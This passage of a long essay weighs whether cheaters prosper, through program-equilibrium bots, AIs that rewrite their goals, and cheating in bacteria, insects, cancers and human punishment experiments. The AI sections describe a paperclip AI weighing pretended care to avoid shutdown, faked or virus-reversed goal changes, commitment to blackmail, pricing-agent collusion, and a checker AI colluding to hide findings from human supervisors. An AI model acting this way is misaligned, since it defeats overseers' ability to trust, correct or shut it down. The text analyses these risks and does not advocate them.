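2. Suppose there is a proof of it. Each copy will find that proof, learn that the other cooperates, and cooperate. The statement will then be true.
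3. The reasoning in the second step needs only the program's text, so the system can prove that the statement is true if it is provable.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement.
5. Each copy finds the proof, provided it searches for long enough, and both cooperate.

The programs' code does not have to match, so FairBots written differently by different people can also cooperate. If AIs could do this, they could trust each other without a shared history. But the proof covers only what the other program will do in this game. FairBot does not take anyone's welfare into account, and it cooperates with ethical and unethical partners alike if it can prove that they will cooperate with it.

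Some programs do even better by being less kind. Danielson built one that cooperates only if the other program would return its cooperation but defect if it defected. It cooperates with copies of itself but defects against a program that cooperates unconditionally, earning 5 points where a constrained maximiser would earn 3. Barasz and colleagues designed a similar program, PrudentBot. When agents can read each other completely, they can see that it is safe to cheat an agent that is good to everyone. Such transparency rewards readiness to retaliate, which is only a small part of being ethical.

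Cooperation can also be on unequal terms. Tennenholtz proved a version of the folk theorem for programs, so two programs that read each other can commit to a very unequal division of the gains. Gauthier tries to exclude very unequal terms with a separate theory of bargaining, which says that rational parties minimize the largest relative concession anyone has to make. Reading a partner's code doesn't by itself give an agent any reason to accept that theory.

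### AIs that rewrite their own goals

Bostrom's trading program rewrites itself to value promises so that suppliers will trust it, which makes it an exception to the rule that agents preserve their goals. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that such exceptions could be common. They think an AI would usually rewrite its goals only if it expects the change to serve its old goals, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goals.

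Sometimes other agents will respond only if the AI actually changes its goals, as Bostrom's suppliers would, and not if it keeps the old goals and just behaves as the new ones require.

An AI that can rewrite its goals also has less reason to protect its reputation, because if it publicly broke its word, it could regain trust by modifying itself. And if everyone knows that an AI could make itself honest, its failure to do so looks suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that would compel you to tell the truth. If you could cast it before a first date or a business negotiation, people would wonder why you didn't.

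However, the AI wouldn't necessarily make itself honest about everything. Suppose it has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers who know it is strong will leave, attackers who know it is weak will destroy it, and attackers who are unsure will only raid the fields. An AI that cannot lie will announce that the castle is strong when it is, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the AI loses 100 points when the castle is destroyed and 20 when the fields are raided, an honest AI loses 50 points on average, while an AI that everyone knows to be a liar loses only 20.

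An AI could also benefit from changing itself in ways that are worse than dishonesty. It might make itself unwilling to accept less than $80 when dividing $100 with someone, so that the other person has to take $20 or nothing. It might also become the kind of agent that carries out its threats, which would make it better at blackmail. Others would believe its threats because they could see that it was committed to carrying them out, just as suppliers could see that the trading program was committed to keeping its promises.

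Miller and colleagues think competition could push this very far. They imagine many AIs with the same technology competing for the resources they need to survive, where falling slightly behind means death and nobody agrees to limit the competition. An AI that gives more weight to influencing its peers, and less to its original goal, gains a small advantage, and the others have to match it or die. The survivors may all end up with nearly the same goals, close to the best ones for surviving among agents like themselves. Miller and colleagues stress that this might not happen, because different goals might suit different places, for example, or a population might settle into a mixture of aggressive and passive agents.

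This is probably the best available account of how AIs with arbitrary goals could converge. It contradicts what Miller and colleagues call the strong orthogonality thesis, that nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in any given environment. It is compatible with the weak thesis, that nearly any such combination is possible in some environment. The goals would converge on whatever influences other powerful agents, which might include keeping promises to them but needn't include kindness to anyone else.

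The paper's abstract says that "nothing in our analysis weakens arguments concerning the risks of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would have no reason to change its goals to please anyone. The paper opens with a more hopeful story, in which a paperclip-making AI gives a third of its concern to its programmers and another third to humanity while it is still weak, so that people won't turn it off. It first considers pretending to care about them, and decides against it only because the programmers would be too likely to catch it.

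### Mimics and hidden reversals

If the AI can pretend to change without being caught, pretending is better for it than changing, because it gets the same trust and keeps its old goals. The same incentive exists wherever agents reward signs of good character. A con man, for example, may take more care to look honest than an honest man does. The reward attracts anyone who finds it easier to produce the sign than to have the character.

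In Gauthier's formula, successful mimics raise *s*. If *s* rises from 20 to 40 per cent while *p* stays at 80 per cent, the ratio of *p* to *s* falls from 4 to 2. With *u*₂ at 2/3 and *u*₁ at 1/3, constraint then has no advantage, even if nearly everyone is constrained. Honest agents can respond with stricter tests. If a stricter test reduced *s* to 10 per cent and *p* to 50 per cent, constraint would have the advantage again as long as more than a quarter of the population was constrained. But the honest agents would then fail to cooperate in half of their meetings with each other.

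An AI could also change its goals sincerely but arrange for the change to be temporary. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might hide a virus near its code that later restores its old goals. After the change, the AI would sincerely want to keep its new goals and might not know about the virus, so it could pass any test of sincerity. Miller and colleagues expect AIs to use resources searching themselves for such traps, and others to trust AIs less because the traps are possible.

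Even without a virus, a series of honest changes to an AI's goals can go badly. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. They form an alliance, and each adopts both goals equally. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because by their shared goals the extra thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips. After two changes that each seemed good at the time, the first AI now wants to destroy paperclips. It could have protected itself by refusing any later change that was bad for its original goal, but a partner would trust it less if its old goal still had that much control over its new ones.

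### Reading large neural networks

FairBot is short enough for another program to analyse, but a large language model isn't. The code that runs the model may also be fairly short, but its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, which nobody wrote to express a goal. A company can publish all of these numbers without revealing whether the model will keep a promise. Hall's proposal assumes that an AI has a separate utility function to publish, but these models don't have one.

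In 2025 and 2026, researchers could identify some of the concepts that large models represent internally and trace some of the steps by which a model reached an answer. These methods covered only part of what happens inside a model, and none could reliably list a model's goals or rule out a hidden one. Behavioural tests were also limited, because some models could often tell when they were being tested. A superintelligence might be much better at understanding other AIs, but the AIs it most needed to understand might also be much better at hiding things.

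Miller and colleagues point out that an AI's conduct also reveals its goals. A deceptive AI would have to keep acting against its own interests to hide them, and an AI spread over many light-years would find it hard to coordinate the deception. These difficulties are real, but they may be small for an AI that needs to deceive people for only a few months.

AIs could make inspection easier by rebuilding themselves in a simpler form. Miller and colleagues predict that many AIs would adopt goals that others can easily verify, and suggest that a group of them could submit to a trusted program that reads their code and reveals only their goals. This would work only if the inspected code were the code actually running, and if the AI could not delegate wrongdoing to another program that nobody had inspected.

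### Cooperation against outsiders

In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the players are criminals, and the public is better off if they betray each other. Two shops that could both charge high prices face the same kind of choice, because each is tempted to undercut the other, and customers benefit when they do. If the shops used pricing programs that could read each other's code, each program could check that the other would keep its price high, and customers would pay more. Some AI agents in simulated markets have already colluded, even without anything as reliable as a proof that the others would cooperate.

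Verification could also undermine a common proposal for keeping AIs safe, having one AI check another's work. The checker is useful only if it reports what it finds. If both AIs would benefit from its silence, and each can verify that the other will keep a secret, they can make a bargain without their human supervisors knowing. This would be much riskier for two AIs that couldn't trust each other.

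People would have trouble joining such arrangements even if the AIs were willing. A human can't publish the code of her mind, so an AI that cooperated only after seeing a proof would defect against her even if she were honest. It might accept weaker evidence from humans, such as a contract or a long record of fair dealing, but then it would be relying on the courts and reputations that verification was supposed to replace.

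## Whether cheaters prosper in living systems

Many bacteria, plants and insects cooperate, and some cheat, even though they can't read one another's code or look up one another's records. Studying them shows what happens to cheating when none of them are reasoning about it.

Biologists call an individual a cheater if it gains from a cooperative trait without contributing its share. The word doesn't imply a motive, since a bacterium may become a cheater because a copying error has disabled one of its genes. *The evolution of cheating in viruses* defines cooperation as an act or trait that natural selection maintains because it benefits another individual. Elephant dung feeds beetles, but producing it isn't cooperation in this sense, because elephants would produce dung even if there were no beetles.

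An individual that contributes nothing isn't always a cheater either. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* applies a stricter test to *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When its cells starve, they gather into a mound called a fruiting body, where some turn into hardy spores. A strain that makes unusually few spores on its own is a defector, but it counts as a cheater only if it exploits a cooperative strain well enough to outdo that strain when the two are mixed.

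Once cheaters appear, the group may suppress them almost entirely, they may persist as a stable minority, or they may spread until the group collapses. The selection argument works only if cheaters do worse than cooperators. But unless mutation keeps producing new cheaters, a stable minority of them must be reproducing as fast as the cooperators around them, because otherwise their share would shrink.

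### When cheating pays less as it spreads

*Pseudomonas* bacteria often run short of iron, so they release molecules called siderophores that bind it. Any nearby cell with the right receptor can then take in the iron, including a cell that spends no resources making siderophores.

In *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats*, researchers mixed normal *Pseudomonas fluorescens* (the cooperators) with a mutant (the cheat) that couldn't make pyoverdin, the species' main iron-scavenging molecule. The mixtures grew for 48 hours, or about six generations. The mutant did better among cooperators than alone, both when it made up half the mixture and when it began as one cell in 10,000. In the half-and-half mixture, the cooperators did worse than they did alone.

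Cheaters can keep their advantage as they spread, because a shortage of cooperators hurts the remaining cooperators as well as the cheaters. Suppose that making siderophores reduces a cell's growth by 1 unit and that every cell gets an equal share of the iron these molecules collect. A cheater then outgrows its cooperating neighbours by 1 unit whether cheaters are rare or common, so cheaters keep spreading until there is hardly any iron to share.

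The result changes if producers keep some iron for themselves. Let *x* be the share of cells that produce siderophores. Suppose this iron is worth 4 units to a producer when no other cell is producing, and that its value falls steadily to zero as *x* rises to 1.

1. A producer gains 4(1 − *x*) from its private iron and pays 1.
2. Producing pays when 4(1 − *x*) > 1, which means when *x* is below three-quarters.
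3. Cheating pays when *x* is above three-quarters.
4. The population therefore settles at three-quarters producers and one-quarter cheaters.

So in this model cheating limits itself only because cooperators get something that cheaters don't.

Cheaters are predicted to gain most where cooperation is most common. *Privatisation rescues function following loss of cooperation* reports that experiments have confirmed this, and explains that cooperators in such places bear a greater burden. By the same reasoning, it predicts that "super-cooperators", which make unusually large amounts of siderophore, are especially easy to exploit. This counts against the view that an agent does best by being more cooperative than those around it. The paper also reports that, among bacteria from infected human lungs, strains that had stopped making the siderophore kept the receptor for it only if other cells were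 still producing it, as one would expect of cheaters.

Cheaters also prosper only if cheating saves them something. In *Nutrient limitation determines the fitness of cheaters in bacterial siderophore cooperation*, Sexton and Schuster (2017) grew *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* with limited supplies of different nutrients. Its siderophore consists largely of carbon and nitrogen, so making it slows growth only when one of these is scarce. Non-producers spread to high frequency when carbon was the limiting nutrient, but not when phosphorus was. *Optimised chronic infection models* tested two mutants that earlier researchers had classified as cheaters. In most of the growth media, both mutants grew as well by themselves as normal bacteria did, so they did not need siderophores from other bacteria. Cooperation may survive in many places just because cooperators give up so little there.

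Rare cheaters have another handicap, unrelated to cooperation. When only one cell in 10,000 is a cheater, a useful mutation in some other trait, such as the ability to digest a sugar, will almost certainly appear first in a cooperator, whose descendants will then spread. *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats* describes this effect. The researchers limited the experiment to 48 hours so that they could measure the advantage of cheating before any such mutation took over.

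Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, but *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron* found both cheating and resistance to it in *Pseudomonas* from soil and fresh water. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, a yeast experiment published in October 2026, varied how densely the cells lived, and so how often they came into contact. It found that density limits the coexistence of cooperators and cheaters.

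### Policing among bees and wasps

In many species of ant, bee and wasp, workers have functioning ovaries but rarely lay eggs. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared two explanations. One is that workers are close relatives of the queen's offspring and pass on their genes by helping them. The other is that laying doesn't benefit a worker because the queen or other workers kill the eggs.

They studied nine species of wasp and the honeybee. They measured the effectiveness of policing by how much less likely a worker's egg was to survive than a queen's. In one set of honeybee trials, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs survived for 24 hours, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs, so policing was 98.5 per cent effective. They also dissected workers to find out how many had active ovaries. Five of the ten species show the range.

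| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, queen absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1% | 30% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98% | 3% | 12% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94% | 8% | 8% |
| *Polistes chinensis*, a paper wasp | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% |

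Fewer workers reproduced in species where policing was more effective, and the correlation was very strong, at −0.94. More workers reproduced in species where they were closely related, which is the opposite of what we would expect if workers helped voluntarily. Ten species is a small sample, but both results held when Wenseleers and Ratnieks accounted for how closely the species were related to each other.

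Colonies that have lost their queen show what happens when policing stops. The proportion of workers with active ovaries rose by far the most in the three species with the strictest policing, and stayed about the same or fell in three others. The comparison is imperfect because a colony without a queen also has much less of a future for its workers to protect.

The workers that kill eggs may not be sacrificing anything. In these insects, males develop from unfertilised eggs. By the usual measure of kinship, a worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to a son of the queen. Her relatedness to another worker's son is half her relatedness to that worker. Honeybee queens mate with many males, so workers' average relatedness to each other is only 0.30, and to each other's sons 0.15. A worker therefore passes on more of her genes if the colony raises the queen's sons instead of other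 workers' sons. She would pass on even more if she were the only worker allowed to lay.

The same calculation gives 0.34 for hornets, so workers should prefer one another's sons to the queen's, yet hornet workers police one another very effectively. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that biologists had concentrated on relatedness and largely ignored how worker reproduction harms the colony. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), a summary of that research, concludes that workers police partly because policing makes the colony more efficient.

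The selection argument's first premise was that capable ethical agents are numerous or strong. Insect policing works without any such agents because the individuals who lose from the cheating can easily find and destroy the cheaters' eggs. But these enforcers protect only what they have a stake in.

### Plants that sanction bacteria

Legumes such as peas and soybeans get nitrogen from rhizobia, bacteria that live in small root swellings called nodules. The bacteria fix nitrogen from the air, turning it into ammonia that the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with carbon compounds. Fixing nitrogen takes a lot of energy. Several strains usually infect the same plant, so a strain that fixes none can live off a plant that the others keep healthy. Legumes can't reliably recognise such strains in advance and keep them out.

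In 2003, a team tested whether soybeans penalise bacteria in their root nodules that fail to fix nitrogen. A mutant that fixes no nitrogen might also grow badly for some unrelated reason, so the researchers used normal bacteria and deprived them of nitrogen. They replaced the air around the nodules with argon, oxygen and only a trace of nitrogen, which cut fixation to an estimated 1 per cent of normal. They did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's roots and to single nodules.

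The idle bacteria's reproductive success fell by about half, although they should have had more energy for growth if the plants had done nothing. Within 48 hours, the affected nodules were letting in less oxygen, which was probably how the plant penalised the bacteria. The bacteria were unlikely to be short of nitrogen, because even at 1 per cent of the normal rate they would have fixed enough to quadruple their numbers during the ten-day test on single nodules.

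Another group tested two soybean varieties with a mutant that couldn't fix nitrogen, and found as many living mutants as normal bacteria in the nodules. Later work on other legumes gives more support to sanctions. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* (2025) reports stopping nitrogen fixation in a relative of alfalfa, both with a mutation and with argon. Both treatments changed the nodules in ways that indicated sanctions, including signs that the plant had activated its defences.

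A third treatment in the same study is more troubling for the selection argument. The researchers gave a large dose of nitrogen fertiliser to plants with normal, cooperative bacteria, and again saw signs of sanctions. These bacteria hadn't cheated, but the plants no longer needed the nitrogen they supplied. The mechanism that protects a plant from cheaters may therefore also penalise cooperative bacteria once the plant has another good source of nitrogen.

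*Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* (2026) finds that pea plants allocate resources to a nodule depending on how well its bacteria can fix nitrogen. *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* (2026) finds that peas sanction whole nodules rather than single cells, and only under some conditions. The swollen cells that fix nitrogen in peas leave no descendants, so starving them one by one would not reduce cheating in the next generation. Penalising the whole nodule can also affect the cells that return to the soil and reproduce, but a cheater that shares a nodule with good fixers might still escape the penalty.

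According to *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, each nodule usually contains the descendants of a single bacterium, which should make escape from sanctions less common, but strains that fix nitrogen poorly are still common in at least some situations. Sanctions seem to reduce cheating without eliminating it.

### Groups of close relatives

When the amoebae of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* run out of food, they gather into a fruiting body. About a quarter of them die to form a stalk, and the rest become spores on top of it. A cheater that avoids the stalk can turn all of its cells into spores. Suppose that groups made up entirely of cheaters produce no spores, and let *c* be the share of a rare cheater's cells that end up in such groups.

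1. Cooperators leave 0.75 spores per cell.
2. Cheaters leave 1 spore per cell among cooperators and none among themselves.
3. On average, a cheater's cells leave 1 − *c* spores each.
4. Cheaters therefore spread only if 1 − *c* is above 0.75, which means that *c* is below 0.25.

In a mixed group of amoebae, the cheater leaves a third more spores per cell than a cooperator, but it still loses overall if more than a quarter of its cells end up among their own kind. In the wild, amoebae in the same fruiting body are nearly always such close relatives that cheaters of this sort shouldn't spread. A search of a natural population found that they didn't normally harm cooperation. In the laboratory, high relatedness controlled a mutant that would have destroyed cooperation in groups of unrelated cells.

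Infections show a similar effect. In *Cooperation and virulence in acute Pseudomonas aeruginosa infections*, researchers infected waxmoth larvae with siderophore producers, non-producers or both. Non-producers grew faster in mixed infections than alone, while producers grew faster alone. The cooperation that helped the bacteria also harmed their hosts, since producers killed the larvae after 12 hours on average instead of about 14.

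Wenseleers and Ratnieks found the effect of relatedness in insects too, in colonies without a queen, where there was no policing to mask it. In these colonies, fewer workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related, with a correlation of −0.79.

If relatives stay near each other, as many microbes do after they divide, cooperators can benefit without having to judge character. They get the same advantage that Gauthier's constrained maximisers would get by arranging to meet one another.

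Competition between groups can also favour cooperation. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* (Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) models groups with varying proportions of cooperators and cheaters. It assumes that cheaters reproduce faster than cooperators even in groups with no cooperators to exploit. This assumption may fit some organisms, but it doesn't fit a slime mould that can't form spores alone.

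### When cheaters ruin the group

Michigan State University announced in 2000 that its researchers had found cheating in *Myxococcus* and that cheaters might be common in the wild. In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) followed mixtures of cheaters and normal cells through several rounds of starvation, spore formation and regrowth. The cheaters spread, and in some populations they drove both themselves and the cooperators extinct.

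*Putting theory to the test* reports a similar result in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, bacteria that digested protein by releasing enzymes around them. The researchers kept four populations in chemostats, vessels in which fresh food flows in while old liquid drains out. Populations of cooperators were stable on their own. When the researchers added mutants that contributed hardly any enzymes, density fell sharply in all four populations. Three collapsed completely, and the fourth survived at very low density.

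The mutants couldn't grow without the cooperators. According to the selection argument, an unethical agent will fail if it needs what others withhold, but the cooperators had no way to stop the mutants from eating the digested protein.

Natural selection has no foresight, so it favors a cheating cell that leaves more descendants today even if the population will collapse next month. Hall would expect an intelligent cheater to foresee the collapse, but one cheater couldn't prevent it by holding back, just as one couldn't prevent the decline of trust in a society.

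Retaliation doesn't always help. *Asymmetric metabolic adaptations undermine stability in microbial syntrophy*, published in 2025, describes two strains of bacteria that depended on each other for nutrients. Selfish variants of one strain appeared, and the other strain produced less of the lysine it had been supplying. The selfish variants adapted quickly, and the exchange between the strains became too small to support them.

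In other cases cooperators have evolved defences. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes a *Myxococcus* population in which long exploitation led to a cooperative strain that suppresses the cheaters, probably with an inhibitory substance. It also describes *Pseudomonas* that release cyanide, which only cooperators can break down. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* finds that cheaters may be unable to exploit cooperators from a lineage that has evolved separately from their own.

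*Strengthen or Weaken*, a 2025 review of bacteria that feed one another, adds that cooperators can be protected by interacting mainly with their neighbours or by forming spatial patterns. It still describes selection for cheating as a threat to these partnerships over evolutionary time.

### Cancer

Nearly all the cells in an animal's body descend from one fertilised egg, so they are about as closely related as cells can be. Mutations nevertheless produce cells that multiply at the body's expense. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, describe cancer as cheating on five foundations of multicellular life. Normal cells limit their own multiplication, die when they should, divide up the body's work, share its resources and maintain their surroundings, whereas cancer cells can fail at all five.

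Most animals' bodies keep cancerous cells in check for most of their lives. According to *Cancer*, a paper on the ecology of the disease, cancer probably appeared almost as soon as multicellular animals did, about a billion years ago. Animals have flourished since then without eliminating it. Evolution can improve their defences, because animals that die young leave fewer offspring. But new mutations arise in every body, and many cancers appear late in life, when they have less effect on how many offspring an animal has.

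Cancer cells may cooperate with one another while still cheating the rest of the body. *Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that in advanced cancers, selection may favour colonies whose cells produce growth factors and other shared benefits. Some cells might even limit their own growth and help related cells multiply.

### Parasites and contagious cancers

A cancer usually dies with its host, if not sooner. A few outlive their hosts by spreading to other animals. *Gene expression in soft-shell clam (Mya arenaria) transmissible cancer reveals survival mechanisms* explains that the cells must enter a new host and survive its immune system. They pass between Tasmanian devils through bites, between dogs during mating, and among clams and other shellfish through seawater.

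The dog cancer began in a single animal, and its cells are still multiplying. *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* puts its age at about 11,000 years, while *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* gives a range of 4,000 to 8,500. The tumours usually shrink after three to nine months and seldom kill, so the cancer has had little effect on the number of dogs.

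This transmissible cancer has also replaced some of its own parts. Its cells have taken in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, from their hosts at least five times. *Horizontal transfer of nuclear DNA in transmissible cancer*, published in 2025, found that the cancer had also picked up a large piece of DNA from outside its own lineage.

Other contagious cancers do much more harm. The older of the two cancers in Tasmanian devils began over 25 years ago and has reached more than 90 per cent of Tasmania, according to *Tyrosine kinase targeting uncovers oncogenic pathway plasticity in Tasmanian devil transmissible cancers*. *No Evidence for Distinct Transcriptomic Subgroups of Devil Facial Tumor Disease (DFTD)* reports that devil populations have crashed by up to 80 per cent. *Centuries of genome instability and evolution in soft-shell clam* estimates that a cancer of soft-shell clams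 is more than 200 years old. *Variation in natural infection outcomes and cancer cell release from soft-shell clams* describes 1980s outbreaks of this type of disease that affected more than 90 per cent of clams in some places on the US east coast.

Contagious cancers are rare, but parasitism in general is common and very old. Only some parasites are cheaters in the strict sense of exploiting a cooperative trait. Cuckoos are cheaters because they exploit the care that other birds give their chicks, while tapeworms just take their hosts' food. Both depend completely on their hosts and survive because the hosts often fail to detect them or can't get rid of them.

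Natural selection favours restraint in a parasite only so far as it helps the parasite reach new hosts. A dog with a contagious tumour that spreads through mating, for example, can infect another dog if it stays well enough to mate. A parasite that usually spreads before its host dies gains less from keeping the host alive. In both cases, the host's suffering affects selection on the parasite only if it affects transmission.

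Sometimes a third party can suppress a cheater when its hosts can't. *Canine Transmissible Venereal Tumor* reports that locally acquired cases have nearly disappeared from Western European countries that strictly control their dog populations. The disease remains widespread in most low-income countries, where more dogs roam and breed freely.

### How the cases compare

| Outcome | Case | What produced it |
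|---|---|---|
| Cheaters almost removed | Honeybee workers that reproduce | Other workers kill their eggs |
| Cheaters almost removed | Destructive mutants in wild slime moulds | Close relatives form groups together |
| Cheaters persist beside cooperators | Rhizobia that fix little nitrogen | Sanctions reduce their numbers but miss some |
| Cheaters persist beside cooperators | Reproducing workers in *Polistes chinensis*, about a third of the total | Policing is weak |
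| Cheaters persist beside their hosts | Contagious cancer in dogs | It is seldom fatal and spreads during mating |
| Cheaters destroy the group | Some *Myxococcus* populations | Cheaters outcompete the cooperators they need |
| Cheaters destroy the group | Three of four *Pseudomonas* chemostats | Cooperators can't keep cheaters from the digested food |
| Cheaters destroy the group | Cancer that kills its host | Mutant cells escape the body's controls |

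The outcome can change with conditions. Honeybees would belong in a different row within weeks of losing their queen. Siderophore non-producers would belong in one row when carbon is scarce and another when phosphorus is scarce.

Cheating continues even where enforcement works best. In honeybee colonies with a queen, workers lay about 7 per cent of the male eggs, but only 37 of the 28,980 adult males that researchers checked were workers' sons. Nearly all the workers' eggs had failed to survive, and the workers that destroy these eggs have to keep doing so for as long as others lay them.

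## Whether cheaters prosper in human societies

People often punish cheats even when they have nothing to gain. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, describe the American petrol queues of 1979, where pushing in led to fistfights and, in one case, a fatal shooting. The drivers who fought were unlikely to meet again. Worker bees that destroy other workers' eggs, by contrast, do gain from it, because the eggs they spare carry more of their own genes.

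### Paying to punish a free rider

Fehr and Gächter tested whether such anger could keep a whole group cooperating. They had 112 students play a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for more than two people. The students played in groups of four, and each received 20 tokens a round, worth real money. They could keep their tokens or put some into a shared project, which paid each member 0.4 tokens for every token put in. Each contributed token therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens but lost the contributor 0.6. If all four put in everything, each finished the round with 32 tokens. If one put in nothing while the other three put in everything, that player finished with 44 and the others with 24.

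The students played ten rounds like this and ten with an extra stage, in which they saw each member's contribution and could assign penalty points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for the round. Giving someone one point cost the punisher one token, and giving ten cost 30. Some groups stayed together throughout, while others changed members every round. Players were anonymous, and nobody could recognise a free rider from an earlier round.

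| Average contribution out of 20 | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that changed every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Groups that stayed together | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The penalty doesn't have to be large to make free riding unprofitable. If each of three full contributors gives a free rider one punishment point, his earnings fall from 44 tokens to about 31, slightly less than he would have earned by contributing, and each punisher loses one token. In groups whose members kept changing, though, a selfish player wouldn't spend even one token on punishment, because any improvement in the free rider's behaviour would benefit whoever met him next. If all the players had been purely selfish, contributions in those groups would presumably have fallen as they did without the punishment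 stage.

So people will often act against cheats even when it leaves them worse off, as the selection argument requires. But they do it partly out of anger, and Hall pointed out that an AI could edit anger out of itself. The punishers needn't be especially ethical themselves. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, identified people who were inclined to live off others' contributions and found that they still did their share of the punishing.

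Groups can sometimes cooperate without the threat of punishment. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017) found in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* that a simple message appealing to players' goodwill could produce high cooperation over many rounds, even when nobody could punish free riders.

### Cities where people punished cooperators

Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran nearly the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and a member could spend one token to make another member lose three. The students were similar in age and mostly middle class, so that differences between cities would be easier to attribute to their societies. Eight of the cities show how much the results varied.

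| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Muscat were slightly more generous than students in Boston until punishment became possible. In five of the 16 cities, the chance to punish made no significant difference to contributions.

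The cities differed much less in how harshly players punished free riders than in how harshly they punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. Herrmann and colleagues call the latter antisocial punishment, and in some cities it was about as severe as the punishment of free riders. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, with a correlation of −0.90.

Revenge is one likely motive. A player who has just lost tokens doesn't know who took them, but can guess that it was one of the generous contributors. In seven cities, people punished in one round clearly handed out more antisocial punishment in the next. The effect was weak in two cities and statistically undetectable in the remaining seven, so revenge probably isn't the only motive. Some players may have resented generous contributors for making them look bad, or wanted to finish ahead of everyone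 else in the group.

Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were readier to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. A sample of 16 cities can't show whether weak norms cause the punishment or the punishment weakens the norms, and undergraduates only roughly represent their countries. But *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) combined the results of many such experiments and found that punishment raised cooperation more where people trusted one another more.

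This is a serious problem for the selection argument, because people can use the power to punish for whatever ends they want. The earlier calculation about false accusations showed that honesty is less advantageous when honest agents sometimes lose their standing by mistake. People in these cities punished cooperators on purpose, which weakens the incentive to cooperate in the same way. A free rider who expects to be punished whether or not he contributes has little reason to start.

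### What punishing costs the punisher

Players may also do better by leaving punishment to others. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 students from the Boston area play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a 75 per cent chance of another round after each round. Some sessions added a third choice, paying 1 unit to make the partner lose 4. Adding this choice raised cooperation from 21 to 52 per cent of choices in one version of the game, and from 43 to 60 per cent in a version where cooperating did the partner more good. But it didn't raise average earnings, because the losses from punishment offset the gains from cooperation.

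The students who earned the most punished the least, and in one version of the experiment the top five never punished. When a partner defected, the top earners usually defected in return, much as in tit for tat. How often a student cooperated or defected had no detectable relation to earnings, so the experiment gives no evidence that cooperative students did better or that cheats did worse than anyone else.

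*When Punishment Pays* objects that a two-player game is the wrong place to look for the benefits of punishment. With a single partner, refusing to cooperate hurts only the cheat, so sacrificing something extra to punish them adds little. In a group of four with a shared project, a player who stops contributing in response to one cheat also hurts the two loyal members. The objection seems right about groups, and it also explains why punishment matters less where people can choose their partners one at a time.

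Punishing free riders may raise earnings in the long run. Engelmann and Nikiforakis describe a 2008 experiment in which fixed groups played 50 rounds instead of ten, and the power to punish raised both cooperation and earnings. Once free riders expect to be punished, the threat is usually enough, and a threat costs nothing. But they note that the experiment limited how people could punish, and outside a laboratory, people who are punished can go after whoever punished them. Cooperation also broke down at the very end, when, National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports, some people took a chance on free riding and others punished with impunity.

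In *Positive interactions promote public cooperation*, Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009) let players recognise one another from round to round and both reward and punish each other. Rewards sustained contributions as effectively as punishments did, and left everyone richer. Withholding a reward from a free rider saves a player money, which makes this sanction much easier to keep up than punishment.

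### Merchants who shared bad news

In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif found something similar outside the laboratory, among the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who shipped goods around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They relied on agents in distant ports. An agent in Sicily could easily claim that the pepper had arrived wet and sold for a low price, then keep the difference. Courts were slow and often couldn't establish what had happened.

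Greif concludes from letters preserved in the storeroom of a Cairo synagogue that the merchants hired agents only from their own community, told each other how the agents behaved, and all refused to employ any agent who had cheated one of them. In about 1055, word spread that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a trader's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he had paid compensation.

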